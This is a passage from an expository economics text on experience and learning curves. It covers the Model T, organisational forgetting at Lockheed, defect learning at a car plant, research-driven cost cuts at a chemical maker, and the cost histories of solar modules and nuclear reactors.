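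BCG's advice made such collisions more likely. In one essay on BCG's website, Bruce Henderson argued that the dominant producer in every business should steadily increase its share. Smaller firms had just as much reason to expand while the market was young, but firms cannot all gain share at once. In *The Application and Misapplication of the Experience Curve*, Henderson (1984) answered the critics by blaming managers who had misunderstood the curve. That is a fair reply to the complaint that costs do not fall by themselves, but a poor one to the titanium dioxide case, where the trouble came from several firms building for growth they could not all have.

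### Nineteen years of the Model T

Henry Ford had followed a similar strategy half a century before BCG. His company introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850 and built more than 15 million by 1927. Hirschmann gives a price of $950 in 1910, when Ford had made 12,292 cars, and $270 in 1926, when it had made 15 million. After inflation, the later price was worth about $200 in 1910 money. Cumulative output had doubled about 10.25 times, so the progress ratio was

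(200 / 950)^(1/10.25) = 0.86

This curve is also drawn through two points, but Baudin reports that Model T prices from 1908 to 1927 form a straight line on log-log paper. Hirschmann's figure of 12,292 may be one year's output rather than the cumulative total. Doubling it would lower the progress ratio by less than two percentage points.

It is much less clear that cumulative output caused the fall in price. Ford said he first cut the price to where he expected to sell more cars, then tried to make a profit at that price. "The new price forces the costs down," he wrote. The price cuts came before the extra sales, so this may be another case of reverse causation. Since Ford said he always made a profit, his costs must have fallen too, but his rate of output had also grown enormously.

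Ford's engineers had designed the car to be cheap to make. Freethink's *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* describes an engine block cast in one piece, and a crankcase and axle housing stamped from sheet steel instead of cast. The crankcase alone took 11 months to develop. Ford kept replacing other parts with pressed steel over the years, which made the car cheaper, but it was still the same car. As long as Ford kept the Model T, it could count on enough identical parts to pay for the presses and dies.

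By 1926 Ford could expect only slow price cuts from further experience. On an 86 per cent curve, lowering the price by another 14 per cent, about $38, would have required another 15 million cars. Ford had taken 18 years to build the first 15 million, and even at twice that average rate the next 15 million would have taken nine. Buyers meanwhile wanted more variety and closed bodies, according to the business historian Walter Kiechel, whom StrategyU quotes. A further $38 off an old design would have done little to meet that demand. General Motors offered what buyers wanted and took over the lead in the market.

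William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne made the Model T the standard warning about the curve in a 1974 *Harvard Business Review* article. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Limits of the learning curve*, Ford had fitted its factories so closely to the Model T that it needed a year to retool them for the Model A. At its average rate since 1908, Ford would have sold a little over $200 million worth of Model Ts in a year. Customers who waited for the Model A would reduce Ford's loss, and the price of new tools would add to it. Ford had also specialised so far that its product innovation declined, which hurt it in the longer term.

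Abernathy and Wayne concluded that a firm that concentrates on minimising cost ends up with "a reduced ability to make innovative changes". Investments that lower the cost of one design make that design harder to change. Suppose a press that stamps only one shape costs $1 million and saves 50 cents a car compared with adaptable machinery. The press recovers its price after two million cars and saves money on every car after that. But when the shape changes, the firm has to buy another press, while a competitor with adaptable machines can reset them.

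A new design also loses some of the experience behind the old one. Hirschmann observed that when an aircraft factory switched to a new model of similar type, direct labour went back to about what the first airplane of the previous model had taken. A manager comparing the two designs at the changeover will therefore find the old one cheaper to make, even if the new one would become cheaper after a few years. The more a firm has cut its costs by following the curve, the larger this difference will be.

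Replacing the Model T was expensive for Ford, but that doesn't prove the machinery was why the company waited so long. Henry Ford may have misjudged what people wanted. Abernathy and Wayne also used shorter examples from airframes and computers, so their argument depends less on one man's judgement. The strategy also kept the Model T selling for 19 years, and a more adaptable factory might never have brought its price down to $270.

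### Lower costs with changing products

Some firms manage to be efficient while making a variety of products. Robinson cites the Japanese manufacturer Sanyo Electric, which between 1975 and 1980 tripled its number of models, cut its inventories by 85 per cent and cut its batch sizes by two-thirds. Its profits rose to about seven times their 1975 level. These figures do not include unit costs, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a factory can only be efficient if it makes one product in large batches. Some car and motorcycle makers instead put the same engines and transmissions into many models, so they gained experience making the expensive parts while changing the rest of the vehicle.

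Fast growth also makes the trade-off less severe. Texas Instruments spent heavily on replacing its semiconductor equipment before it wore out. In an industry growing by more than 60 per cent a year, most firms have to buy a lot of new equipment anyway, and they can choose machines that suit the next design. A firm in a market that has stopped growing has to scrap machines that still work in order to change its design.

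For its fiftieth anniversary, BCG revised its advice and recommended that firms learn both to cut the cost of each product generation and to move repeatedly to the next. Its examples include Netflix, which introduced streaming even though this would take customers from its DVD rental business, and ARM, which designs microprocessors. These examples are weak evidence that one firm can do both, because BCG picked companies that had already succeeded. ARM also leaves manufacturing to its partners, so it does not own a specialised factory like the one Ford had to rebuild.

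How hard it is to change a design probably depends on where the earlier savings came from. Boeing's wartime plant in Seattle cut labour hours mainly by organising the flow of parts and people, and much of that knowledge can apply to another airplane, whereas Ford's dies could make only Model T parts.

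## Inside three private firms: an airliner, a car plant and a chemical maker

How long a cost saving lasts depends partly on whether the knowledge behind it is held by workers, who take some of it with them when they leave, or built into corrected drawings and adjusted tools, which stay in the factory. Industry-wide figures rarely show the difference, but Lockheed, a major carmaker and a Fortune 500 chemical company each let economists use internal records detailed enough to look for it.

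### Why the TriStar's hours rose again

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStars, a wide-bodied airliner, between 1970 and 1984. Output varied between 4 and 42 airplanes a year because the air travel market was unstable and the TriStar competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's own figures for the direct labour hours in 238 of the airplanes. The hours cover parts, assembly and flight testing in California, but not the wings and other large pieces that subcontractors supplied throughout the production run.

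For the first 112 airplanes, the hours look like an ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of 30 per cent. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a peak with the 181st airplane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980, even though cumulative production kept growing. A power law fitted to all 238 airplanes gives a learning rate of only 18 per cent and misses the rise.

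The timing of the peak in hours per airplane counts against several ordinary explanations that Benkard considered. Machinists went on strike for the last three months of 1977, more than two years before the peak. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll during the slump, hours per airplane should have been highest when output was lowest, but they were highest when output had recovered. Economies of scale would have lowered hours as output rose.

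The explanation Benkard prefers is organisational forgetting, the loss of production knowledge over time. Experience in any month is a fraction δ of the previous month's experience plus the previous month's output:

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E is experience, measured in airplanes, and q is the number of airplanes finished in a month. Labour hours are proportional to E^(−b) instead of n^(−b). If δ is 1, no experience is lost and E is ordinary cumulative production. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, so Lockheed lost 4 per cent of its experience every month and 39 per cent in a year (0.96^12 ≈ 0.61).

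Experience shrinks whenever a month's output is smaller than the month's loss. Suppose a factory has experience worth 60 airplanes and loses 2.4 airplanes' worth a month. It has to build about 29 airplanes a year to keep its experience constant. If it builds only one a month, its experience falls to about 46 after one year and 33 after three. With Benkard's exponent of 0.63, hours per airplane rise by 18 per cent in the first year and by 46 per cent over three years, even though cumulative production grows by 36 airplanes.

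Forgetting also limits learning at any constant rate of output. Experience approaches q / (1 − δ), which is 25 months' output when δ is 0.96. Hours therefore level off, whereas in Wright's formula they approach zero. The factory can raise the limit on experience by producing faster. Benkard simulated a TriStar programme with a single model and found that building 40 a year instead of 20 would have cut average labour from about 374,000 hours to 325,000. Under Wright's law the two schedules give the same average, because only the number of airplanes matters.

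This makes it harder to separate the effect of experience from that of the rate of output, since a factory needs a high rate to keep its experience. It may also explain why studies of military airplanes had not found forgetting. Benkard points out that a learning rate of 20 per cent with no forgetting might fit data from a smooth production run about as well as a rate of 25 per cent with some forgetting.

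### Workers, a new version and missing parts

Benkard thinks that most of Lockheed's experience was in its workforce. Much of the work on an airliner is procedural. Workers could spend as long as four weeks on one assembly, so they repeated some tasks only rarely. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid volunteers to learn to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then had them return after breaks of up to 114 days. Bailey suggests that people forget very little of a skill like riding a bicycle but may forget a good deal of a procedure, and that the loss depends on how much they had learned and how long they were away.

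Lockheed's union contract made the effect of layoffs worse. Senior workers whose jobs disappeared could take the jobs of junior ones, who could displace others in turn. When Lockheed expanded again, it had to fill each opening from within the company where possible, even if that meant retraining someone. It then had to fill the job that person had left, so as many as ten people could change jobs because of one opening. According to Lockheed managers, the company had provoked the 1977 strike in a failed attempt to get rid of this rule.

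These details make forgetting plausible, but the hours do not show whether it happened because people left or because the remaining workers were out of practice. At Boeing's wartime plant, by contrast, hours kept falling while experienced workers left, but Boeing was then increasing its output and had added planners and procedures.

A second change at Lockheed complicates the story. In 1978 it began to build the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard gave this version its own stock of experience and counted each older model as a fraction λ of an airplane towards it:

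E500(t) = δ × E500(t − 1) + q500(t − 1) + λ × q1(t − 1)

Here q500 is the output of the new version and q1 the output of the older models. Experience with the -500 counted towards the older models at the same rate. λ was estimated at 0.70, so about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience carried over. The first -500 therefore needed about 25 per cent more labour than an older model would have at that point (0.70^(−0.63) ≈ 1.25). If Lockheed had gone on building the two in equal numbers, each would have needed about 11 per cent more labour than in a single-model programme.

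This is the carry-over that the Stanford Research Institute's estimators had tried to guess with their number B. Benkard could estimate it because the programme was over. He treats 70 per cent as an upper limit on how much experience carries over between entirely different airplanes, which seems reasonable given how much the two TriStars had in common. The estimate is less certain than the one for δ, and ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 in his alternative equations.

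The new version may instead explain the rising hours, because making two versions on one line may be less efficient even if workers forget nothing. An equation with ordinary cumulative production, the rate of output and a simple allowance for the period of joint production fits about as closely as the forgetting equation. Its sum of squared errors is 2.4, compared with 2.9 for forgetting alone and 2.3 for forgetting with partial carry-over. When Benkard put joint production and forgetting into the same equation, the estimated effect of joint production was close to zero, but the standard error was too large to rule out a substantial effect.

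The timing of the rise in hours is better evidence for forgetting than the overall fit is. Hours started to rise before the -500 was introduced, and they kept rising for both versions for about two years afterward, although the number of versions was no longer changing. A fixed penalty for joint production would have raised hours once, and they would then have fallen.

In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that simpler causes explain the costs at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the cost of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes their evidence. They added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the cost equation. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that urgently needs a spare part may ask the manufacturer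 to take it from an unfinished airplane. Their equation followed the MD-80's costs closely, including a rise while output was expanding, and left only a small role for forgetting at Lockheed.

They also looked at costs around strikes, when production workers are away but managers stay. Costs rose a little and soon returned to normal. The small rise is only weak evidence against Benkard, because losing 4 per cent of experience a month would raise hours by only about 8 per cent over a three-month stoppage. The quick recovery is stronger evidence, because in Benkard's equation, if output returns to its old rate and no higher, half of the lost experience is still missing 17 months later.

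Kleiner and colleagues had no figures on parts shortages for the TriStar, so they used a proxy. Shortages are most likely when a manufacturer speeds up production after a slump, which is also when it has the most people to retrain, so a proxy for one could easily pick up the effect of the other. Lockheed probably did lose some knowledge, but the estimate of 39 per cent a year may include the effect of parts shortages, which better records would have separated out.

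### How much experience survives a year

Benkard's estimate is low by the standards of earlier research. In 1990, Argote, Beckman and Epple used the wartime shipyards to estimate how quickly production knowledge disappears. They found a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month, according to a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. After a year, about 14 per cent of a yard's initial knowledge would remain at the lower rate of loss (0.85^12 ≈ 0.14) and about 3 per cent at the higher rate (0.75^12 ≈ 0.03).

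Such a high rate would mean that most shipbuilding experience hardly mattered. If a yard loses a quarter of its experience every month and its output is constant, it can never have more than four months' worth. A yard that delivered ten ships a month would never have more than 40 ships' experience, whether it had built 50 or 300. Yet the tools and shop layouts that saved labour in the Liberty ship yards lasted longer than a few months, and most of the people who knew how to use them stayed longer than that too.

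Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives to estimate the forgetting again. The new estimates were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Thompson's data also allowed for changes in the mix of ships. This matters because a yard's output per hour can fall when it starts on a harder ship, even if everyone remembers how to build the old one.

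Hidalgo puts Thompson's corrected loss at 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave between 48 and 69 per cent after a year. Benkard's 61 per cent falls inside that range, although the agreement means less if the true rate of loss at the yards could be zero. The estimates give good reason to think that old experience can count for less than recent experience, but they do not justify applying one rate of loss to every factory.

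Forgetting also occurs outside airplane and ship production. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a carmaker and finds that forgetting affected the gains from these projects. Carmakers' own assembly plants are a useful contrast with Lockheed because they repeat each task thousands of times a week.

### A car plant's first year with a new model

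Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed an assembly plant while it built about 190,000 cars in a year. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams. It then left the equipment essentially unchanged for the year, so new machinery cannot explain the improvement here, although it could at Calship. The plant's computer system recorded when each of several hundred operations on each car took place and whether anything went wrong.

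Levitt and colleagues measured learning by defects instead of labour hours. The plant often changed the speed of its line because of weak demand or holidays, which would have distorted hours per car. Lafond and colleagues report that a 2013 version of the study also estimates how experience affects labour productivity.

In the middle of August, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Defects fell by 19 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, very close to the 20 per cent in Wright's curve for labour. Cumulative production grew a hundredfold in those first eight weeks, so the rapid early fall and the slower later one lie on nearly the same straight line on a log-log plot.

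Inspectors also checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day, chosen at random, and the cars' scores improved by about 70 per cent over the first eight to ten weeks. Less careful reporting by workers was therefore probably not the only reason that reported defects fell. The most serious defects declined fastest, which suggests that managers were choosing what to fix.

When Levitt and colleagues added a time trend, it showed slightly more defects over time, and the estimated effect of experience grew, so the trend did not account for the improvement. They then tried an equation much like Benkard's and estimated that the plant lost between 3 and 7 per cent of its experience a week. That is about 14 to 28 per cent a month, as fast as the disputed estimates for the shipyards.

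This evidence for forgetting is weak. The equation fitted barely better than one with a simple time trend, and in the weekly data the loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Defects were more common on Mondays than on other days, which could mean that people forgot things over the weekend, but there may be other reasons.

### A new shift and a new version

The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new to the job and had spent one week watching the first shift. They had slightly fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and their defect rate averaged 5 to 10 per cent lower over the year. If the improvement had come mainly from the first shift's skill, the newcomers should have started with many more defects.

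The second shift's own learning curve is therefore almost flat at first. In the daily data, its learning exponent, based only on the cars it had built itself, is 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the first shift. Because the plant had solved so many problems before the second shift began, an analyst with only that shift's records might conclude that a factory hardly improves as it builds more cars.

The plant introduced a second version of the car in December and a third in March, both built on the same platform as the first. Each began with a high defect rate, even though the workers had months of experience by then. The second version took four weeks to match the first, but the third never matched it. In the last 12 weeks of the year, the third averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for the other two.

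Starting production of the third version also raised defects in the first by nearly 30 per cent for a time. The third was a specialised form of the first, so Levitt and colleagues suspect that the staff who knew how to solve its problems had to neglect the first version. Lockheed had a comparable setback with the -500, but the car plant's records show more clearly what had failed to carry over. Much of the plant's knowledge must have been specific to the parts, tools and procedures for a particular car, because new workers did well with a version already in production while experienced workers struggled with an unfamiliar one.

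The same pattern held at individual workstations. A fifth of them accounted for more than 80 per cent of all defects, and the stations with the most defects on one shift usually had the most on the other, though different people worked there. The cause could have been an awkward tool, a poor procedure or a batch of bad parts, and fixing any of these would help both shifts.

The plant had a routine for making such fixes. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and managers came round about every two weeks to deal with those they could solve at reasonable cost. Workers still did much of the learning, but what one of them noticed could be built into an adjusted tool or a new instruction, so the next worker did not have to rediscover it.

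Levitt and colleagues also used absences to test how much the defect rate depended on particular workers. Defects were somewhat higher when more people were away, but keeping absences at the level of the plant's better periods would have reduced average defects by only about 1 per cent.

This is a weaker test than the second shift, because team members rotated through each other's tasks and could cover for someone who was missing, and most absent workers soon came back. The result does not show what would happen if a plant laid off much of its workforce for two years, as an aircraft maker might. The first shift may also have taught the second most of what it knew in that one week. Levitt and colleagues doubt this, because even perfect teaching would only have made the two shifts equal. But the second shift's small lead might have other causes, such as how its workers were chosen or fewer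 interruptions.

Fewer defects also do not translate directly into a lower unit cost. Each additional defect was associated with about 48 cents more in early warranty payments, so 60 fewer defects saved about $29 a car, or $5.4 million over the year's production. These figures leave out the labour used to fix defects in the plant, warranty claims after the first year and any effect on what buyers would pay, so the study is much better at explaining how a factory improves than at measuring how much money the improvement saves.

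### Research at a chemical maker

At the car plant, making cars at least revealed the problems. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) found that costs at a large chemical maker fell with cumulative production for a different reason. They estimated separate learning curves for 221 of its specialty chemicals, then used its detailed cost and research records and information from its staff to find out why some chemicals had become cheaper faster than others.

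Costs were most strongly related to cumulative production for chemicals on which the company had carried out specific projects, above all process research. Process research is the search for a cheaper way to make the same product, such as a reaction that wastes less raw material. The product can therefore count as a fixed design even when the method of making it changes a lot.

At this company, production experience generally neither prompted the chemists' research nor informed it. Cumulative production mattered because it was related to expected future sales, and those determined which projects were worth paying for.

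Suppose a chemical costs $10 a kilogram to make, and a research project would cut that to $9. If the company expects to sell another million kilograms, the project will save $1 million, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. If the company expects to sell only 50,000 kilograms, the project will save $50,000 and probably isn't worth starting.

If the company expects to sell as much in future as it has sold so far, its expected sales double each time cumulative production doubles, and projects that cost nearly twice as much become worthwhile. If every doubling justifies one more project, and each project cuts the cost of the chemical by a tenth, that cost will follow a 90 per cent curve exactly. An analyst would report a learning rate of 10 per cent, although nobody had learned anything from making the chemical.

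In that case, cumulative production measures the incentive to do research, but only while past sales are a good guide to future ones. A long-established chemical with no future sales would have a large cumulative output, yet the company would have no reason to spend more on research into it. A new chemical with a large signed contract would have no cumulative output, but the company might pay for research before making the first batch. Wright's law predicts the same saving from another doubling in both cases.

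This changes the Boston Consulting Group's advice to its clients. A firm with a large market share could still have the lowest costs, because it can spread a research project over more units than its rivals can. But its advantage would come from the sales it expects, not from selling many units below cost in a market that is about to disappear. The same applies to a government that wants to make a product cheaper. If most of the saving comes from research, one large order with no prospect of another gives a manufacturer little reason to begin a project, whereas a believable promise of future orders could lower costs early.

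### What cumulative production measures

Research may matter less in other industries. Making specialty chemicals depends on reactions and equipment, so workers can save less labour through practice than they can when assembling an airliner. Sinclair and colleagues also studied only one company, which may have organised its research unusually far from production.

Studies of other factories, reviewed in *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011), show that deliberate work can matter more than the number of units made. In semiconductor manufacturing, Hatch and Mowery found that when a process was new, the accumulated work of engineers, rather than cumulative production, raised the share of usable chips. Once the process was mature, both did. Adler and Clark compared two departments of one manufacturer and found that engineering work raised productivity in one and disrupted it in the other,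 while training had the opposite effect in each.

In a tyre-cord factory that Lapré and colleagues studied, some projects reduced waste faster because they both explained a problem and found a solution that worked on the production line. Projects that only explained a problem slowed the improvement. Many of these came from the company's central research staff, whose ideas were not ready for a full-scale factory. Research can evidently lower costs without much help from production, as it did at the chemical maker, but it can also fail without that help.

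Evidence from the tyre-cord factory also supports Mishina's choice of measure for Boeing. The factory's highest output so far explained its improvement much better than cumulative production or elapsed time did. Lapré knew of only two studies that had compared all three measures, his own and Mishina's, and both favoured highest output so far. Two studies are too few to justify replacing cumulative production as the standard measure, but their results are another sign that a factory's workers may learn most when they have to solve a new problem.

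Levitt and colleagues mention another reason output and efficiency might rise together. A plant may deliberately run slowly when it starts making a new product, so that people have time to find and fix faults. As the faults disappear, managers speed up the line. Cumulative production and quality then increase together because both depend on how much effort has gone into solving problems. A plant that ran at full speed from the first day would accumulate production faster, but it might learn less from each car.

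Anyone who wants to cut costs needs to know which of these explanations is right. Producing more would lower costs at the car plant only if managers kept acting on what workers reported, and at the chemical company only if the extra production raised expected sales.

Adding research spending to the equation may not separate its effect from that of experience, because the two often grow equally steadily. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of energy technologies by Söderholm and Sundqvist that included both. When Söderholm and Sundqvist also added a time trend, the trend accounted for most of the effect they had attributed to research, while the effect of experience stayed about the same. This is some evidence that experience is more than a stand-in for research in energy technology. It is much less direct than the chemical company's records, which show why managers chose each project.

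## Solar modules and nuclear reactors compared

The chemical maker's product stayed the same while research changed how the company made it. In experience curves for energy technologies, the product usually changes too. Analysts plot cost per watt of generating capacity against the total watts manufacturers have ever supplied, whatever the design.

Aircraft estimators had to guess how much experience with old models counted towards a new one. Measuring solar production in watts avoids this guess, because a new type of panel adds its watts to the same running total. But a better design then lowers the measured unit cost even if each panel costs as much to make as before. Suppose a panel costs $100 to make and delivers 100 watts in full sun. If engineers switch to cells that deliver 125 watts from the same area at the same cost, the cost per watt falls from $1 to 80 cents. That is as much as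 an 80 per cent curve predicts for a doubling of cumulative production, yet the factory still spends $100 on every panel.

Real panels changed much more than this. Data from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) imply that a typical module, the framed panel of connected cells, delivered 58 watts in 1980 and cost about $1,700 in 2015 dollars. A typical module in 2012 delivered nearly 300 watts and cost about $320. Costs therefore fell by a factor of five per module and 27 per watt.

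The cost of solar modules per watt has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s. The same pattern in prices is called Swanson's law, after Richard Swanson, the founder of the panel maker SunPower, who presented such curves at technical conferences. The match with Wright's 20 per cent is probably a coincidence, since Wright measured the labour needed to build an airplane that hardly changed.

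### Dividing up the fall in solar costs

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik wanted to know what had changed in the modules and factories to make a watt cheaper. Instead of correlating cost with production, they wrote an equation for what a module costs to make. In simplified form it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Yield is the share of output that is not faulty. The silicon cost depends on the price of purified silicon and on how much of it goes into each wafer, the thin slice from which a manufacturer makes a cell. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Per module, they are proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.27, so doubling the size of a plant cuts them by 17 per cent.

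The harder step is to share out the saving when several things improve at once. Suppose a cost of $100 falls to $25 because a factory halves both the material in each unit and the price of that material. Either change alone would have saved $50, but the two together saved $75, not $100. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this double counting with logarithms. If one part of the cost falls from C₁ to C₂, an improvement that by itself would divide that part by r receives the share

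(C₁ − C₂) / (ln C₁ − ln C₂) × ln r

In the example, the first factor is $54.10 and ln 2 is 0.693, so each change accounts for $37.50, and the shares add up to $75.

The silicon in a module cost $10.88 per watt in 1980 and $0.56 in 2001. The first factor, the logarithmic mean of these two costs, is $3.48. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that the module turns into electricity, rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and ln(13/8) is 0.486. Multiplying the two shows that higher efficiency accounts for about $1.69 of the saving on silicon. Higher efficiency also spread the other materials and the factory costs over more watts, so in total it contributed $5.96 of the $24.99 fall in module cost per watt.

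| What changed | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | New design |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | Design, manufacture and input prices |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% | Input price |
| Silicon used per wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% | About half design, half manufacture |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% | New design |
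| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% | Manufacture |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | Manufacture |
| Remaining factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% | Unclear |

The last column shows roughly whether each saving came from a change to the module itself. Efficiency rose because engineers gave cells textured surfaces, anti-reflective coatings and treatments that reduce losses at the surface. These count as new designs, as do larger wafers. Silicon use fell partly because wafers were thinned from 500 micrometres to 180, which is a design change, and partly because factories wasted less silicon in sawing them, which is a manufacturing improvement. By this classification, about 41 per cent of the saving came from new design and about 25 per cent from better or larger-scale manufacture. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon and from other materials, where the data don't separate design from manufacture.

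The boundary is not sharp, because a thinner wafer is useful only if a factory has a saw that can cut it without breaking it. Still, making a fixed design more cheaply could not have produced most of this decline.

The shares for the whole period are shares of dollars saved, so the early years weigh heavily in them. Of the $27.99 fall in the cost of a watt, $24.99 came before 2001. Wright's law is about percentages, and the later period counts for much more in percentages than in dollars, since cost fell by 86 per cent before 2001 and by another 74 per cent afterwards. If we weight the two periods by the logarithm of the fall, plant size accounts for about 19 per cent of the decline, the same as efficiency. The typical plant made 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

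An earlier study, *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006), attributed 46 per cent of the fall in cost up to 2001 to plant size, compared with 8 per cent in the later study. Nemet had let every cost fall with plant size and had left out materials other than silicon, whereas Kavlak and colleagues applied economies of scale only to the costs of running the factory. The later assumption seems more realistic, because a larger plant does not need less glass for each module. But the difference shows that these percentages depend on how an analyst writes the cost equation. Both studies found that efficiency was a major cause of the fall, and Nemet also found that learning by doing could explain little of it.

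### Research, scale and practice

To compare research with learning by doing, Kavlak and colleagues assigned a cause to each change in the table. They credited efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, yield to learning by doing, and plant size to economies of scale. They split the other materials equally between research and scale. Over the whole period, research accounts for 59 per cent of the saving, scale for 22 and learning by doing for 7. Between 2001 and 2012, their figures add up to about 43 per cent for research and 46 for scale.

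The 7 per cent for learning by doing depends partly on how the term is defined. Kavlak and colleagues counted only small improvements that came from repeating routine production. If operators noticed a fault in the saws and engineers then redesigned them, the saving would count as research. Some of the gains in wafer area and silicon use may also have come from the factory floor, and the share for learning by doing rose when Kavlak and colleagues allowed for this. Learning by doing still seems unlikely to be the main cause, because so much of the saving came from better cells.

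Buying solar panels still helped lower their cost. Larger markets paid for larger factories and gave firms a reason to do research, much as expected sales did at the chemical maker. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, contributed about 60 per cent of the decline. They add the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that private firms did that half and did it because of the market. If private research had no effect, the share would be about 30 per cent. They also attribute all the growth in plant size to the policies, although some buyers would have wanted solar panels anyway.

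Green (2019) objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This is a fair point about history. The breakdown shows which features of a module saved money, but no cost equation can rule out that other people would have improved them decades later or not at all.

Some important know-how came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and the price of silicon depended on the chip industry. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) identified 81 innovations since 1970 that affected the cost of solar systems. Chip making supplied the standard way to grow large silicon crystals and several of the furnaces and coating processes. Other innovations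 came from electronics, metallurgy and the oil industry. The count doesn't measure how much each innovation saved, but the 2018 study estimated that at most 23 per cent of the decline came from outside the industry.

Even a smaller share of savings from chip making would complicate Wright's law. Cumulative solar capacity does not include the silicon crystals that chip makers grew, so on a cost curve for solar modules, some savings that came from chip makers' experience look like the result of panel makers' own. Panel makers would have gotten those savings even if they had produced less.

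### France's standard reactors

French nuclear power turned out to be a much worse setting for learning than it had looked. From the early 1970s, France built 58 pressurised-water reactors with a total capacity of 66 gigawatts. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered them in large batches and managed their construction. The reactors came in three sizes, and EDF made design changes only between batches. Safety rules were stable, and public opposition had little effect on policy.

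The costs of individual reactors were not public when Arnulf Grubler wrote *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), so he estimated them from EDF's total construction spending in each year. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls, and used this pattern to divide each year's total among the reactors being built. His best estimate was that a kilowatt of capacity cost about 4,200 francs in 1974, 7,000 in 1984 and 14,500 for the last four reactors, at 1998 prices.

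On a log-log plot, reactor cost per kilowatt rises with cumulative capacity, so the learning exponent b in Wright's law is negative. Grubler calls this "negative learning". Even a rising power law fits poorly, because the slope changes abruptly at about 30 gigawatts. Cost per kilowatt rose by roughly two-thirds up to that point and then doubled over the remaining 36 gigawatts.

Grubler blames changes of design more than safety rules. EDF built the first 34 reactors, of 900 megawatts each, to an American design under licence from Westinghouse. It then moved to 1,300 megawatts, expecting larger units to be cheaper per kilowatt. More complicated building sites, longer construction and repairs to faults in the new design cancelled any savings from larger components. French manufacturers also gradually replaced Westinghouse's parts with their own. The last four reactors, the N4 series, had a wholly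 French design and took an average of 126 months to build, twice as long as the first six. Grubler thinks the nuclear establishment wanted technological independence and exports, but no other country bought an N4.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, published the construction costs of all 58 reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compared them with Grubler's estimates, which turned out to be about right for the early reactors but much too high for the later ones. The audited costs rose by 3.76 per cent a year on average, compared with 8.97 per cent in Grubler's estimates, and the most expensive pair of reactors cost about twice as much per megawatt as the cheapest. A good part of the increase Grubler found came from the way he had divided up EDF's spending.

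With the audited figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque could also measure experience by the number of earlier French reactors of any kind, of the same size, or of the same type. Costs did not fall with the total number built, but they did fall with the number of the same type. That would reconcile France's record with Wright's original curve for a single design.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the study had only 29 pairs of reactors, and reactor size, total experience and construction time rose together. An ordinary regression gave a saving of 0.6 per cent for each earlier reactor of the same type, with a margin of error larger than the estimate. The effect became clear only after Escobar Rangel and Lévêque combined the overlapping variables into a few composite ones and discarded those that varied least. They also found that reactors with better safety records had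 cost more to build, so safety may have contributed more to costs than Grubler allowed.

In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) compared reactors in France and the United States. They found that experience with earlier reactors lowered costs only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant and manages its construction, built the same model again. Standard designs also lowered costs indirectly by shortening construction.

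### American and South Korean reactors

American costs rose much further. The overnight cost per megawatt, which excludes interest during construction, was seven times as high for the last of 104 reactors as for the first, after adjusting for inflation. Many utilities ordered the reactors, which used two types of technology and varied in size and layout from site to site. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its safety rules.

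Cumulative American capacity therefore combines many projects whose builders could learn little from one another. Some American studies found savings from experience, but only where a utility managed its own construction. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report two explanations. On other projects, experienced contractors may have kept the savings by charging more, or they may have had little reason to save because their contracts reimbursed whatever they spent. In either case, a curve of what utilities paid would not fully reflect what builders had learned or could have learned.

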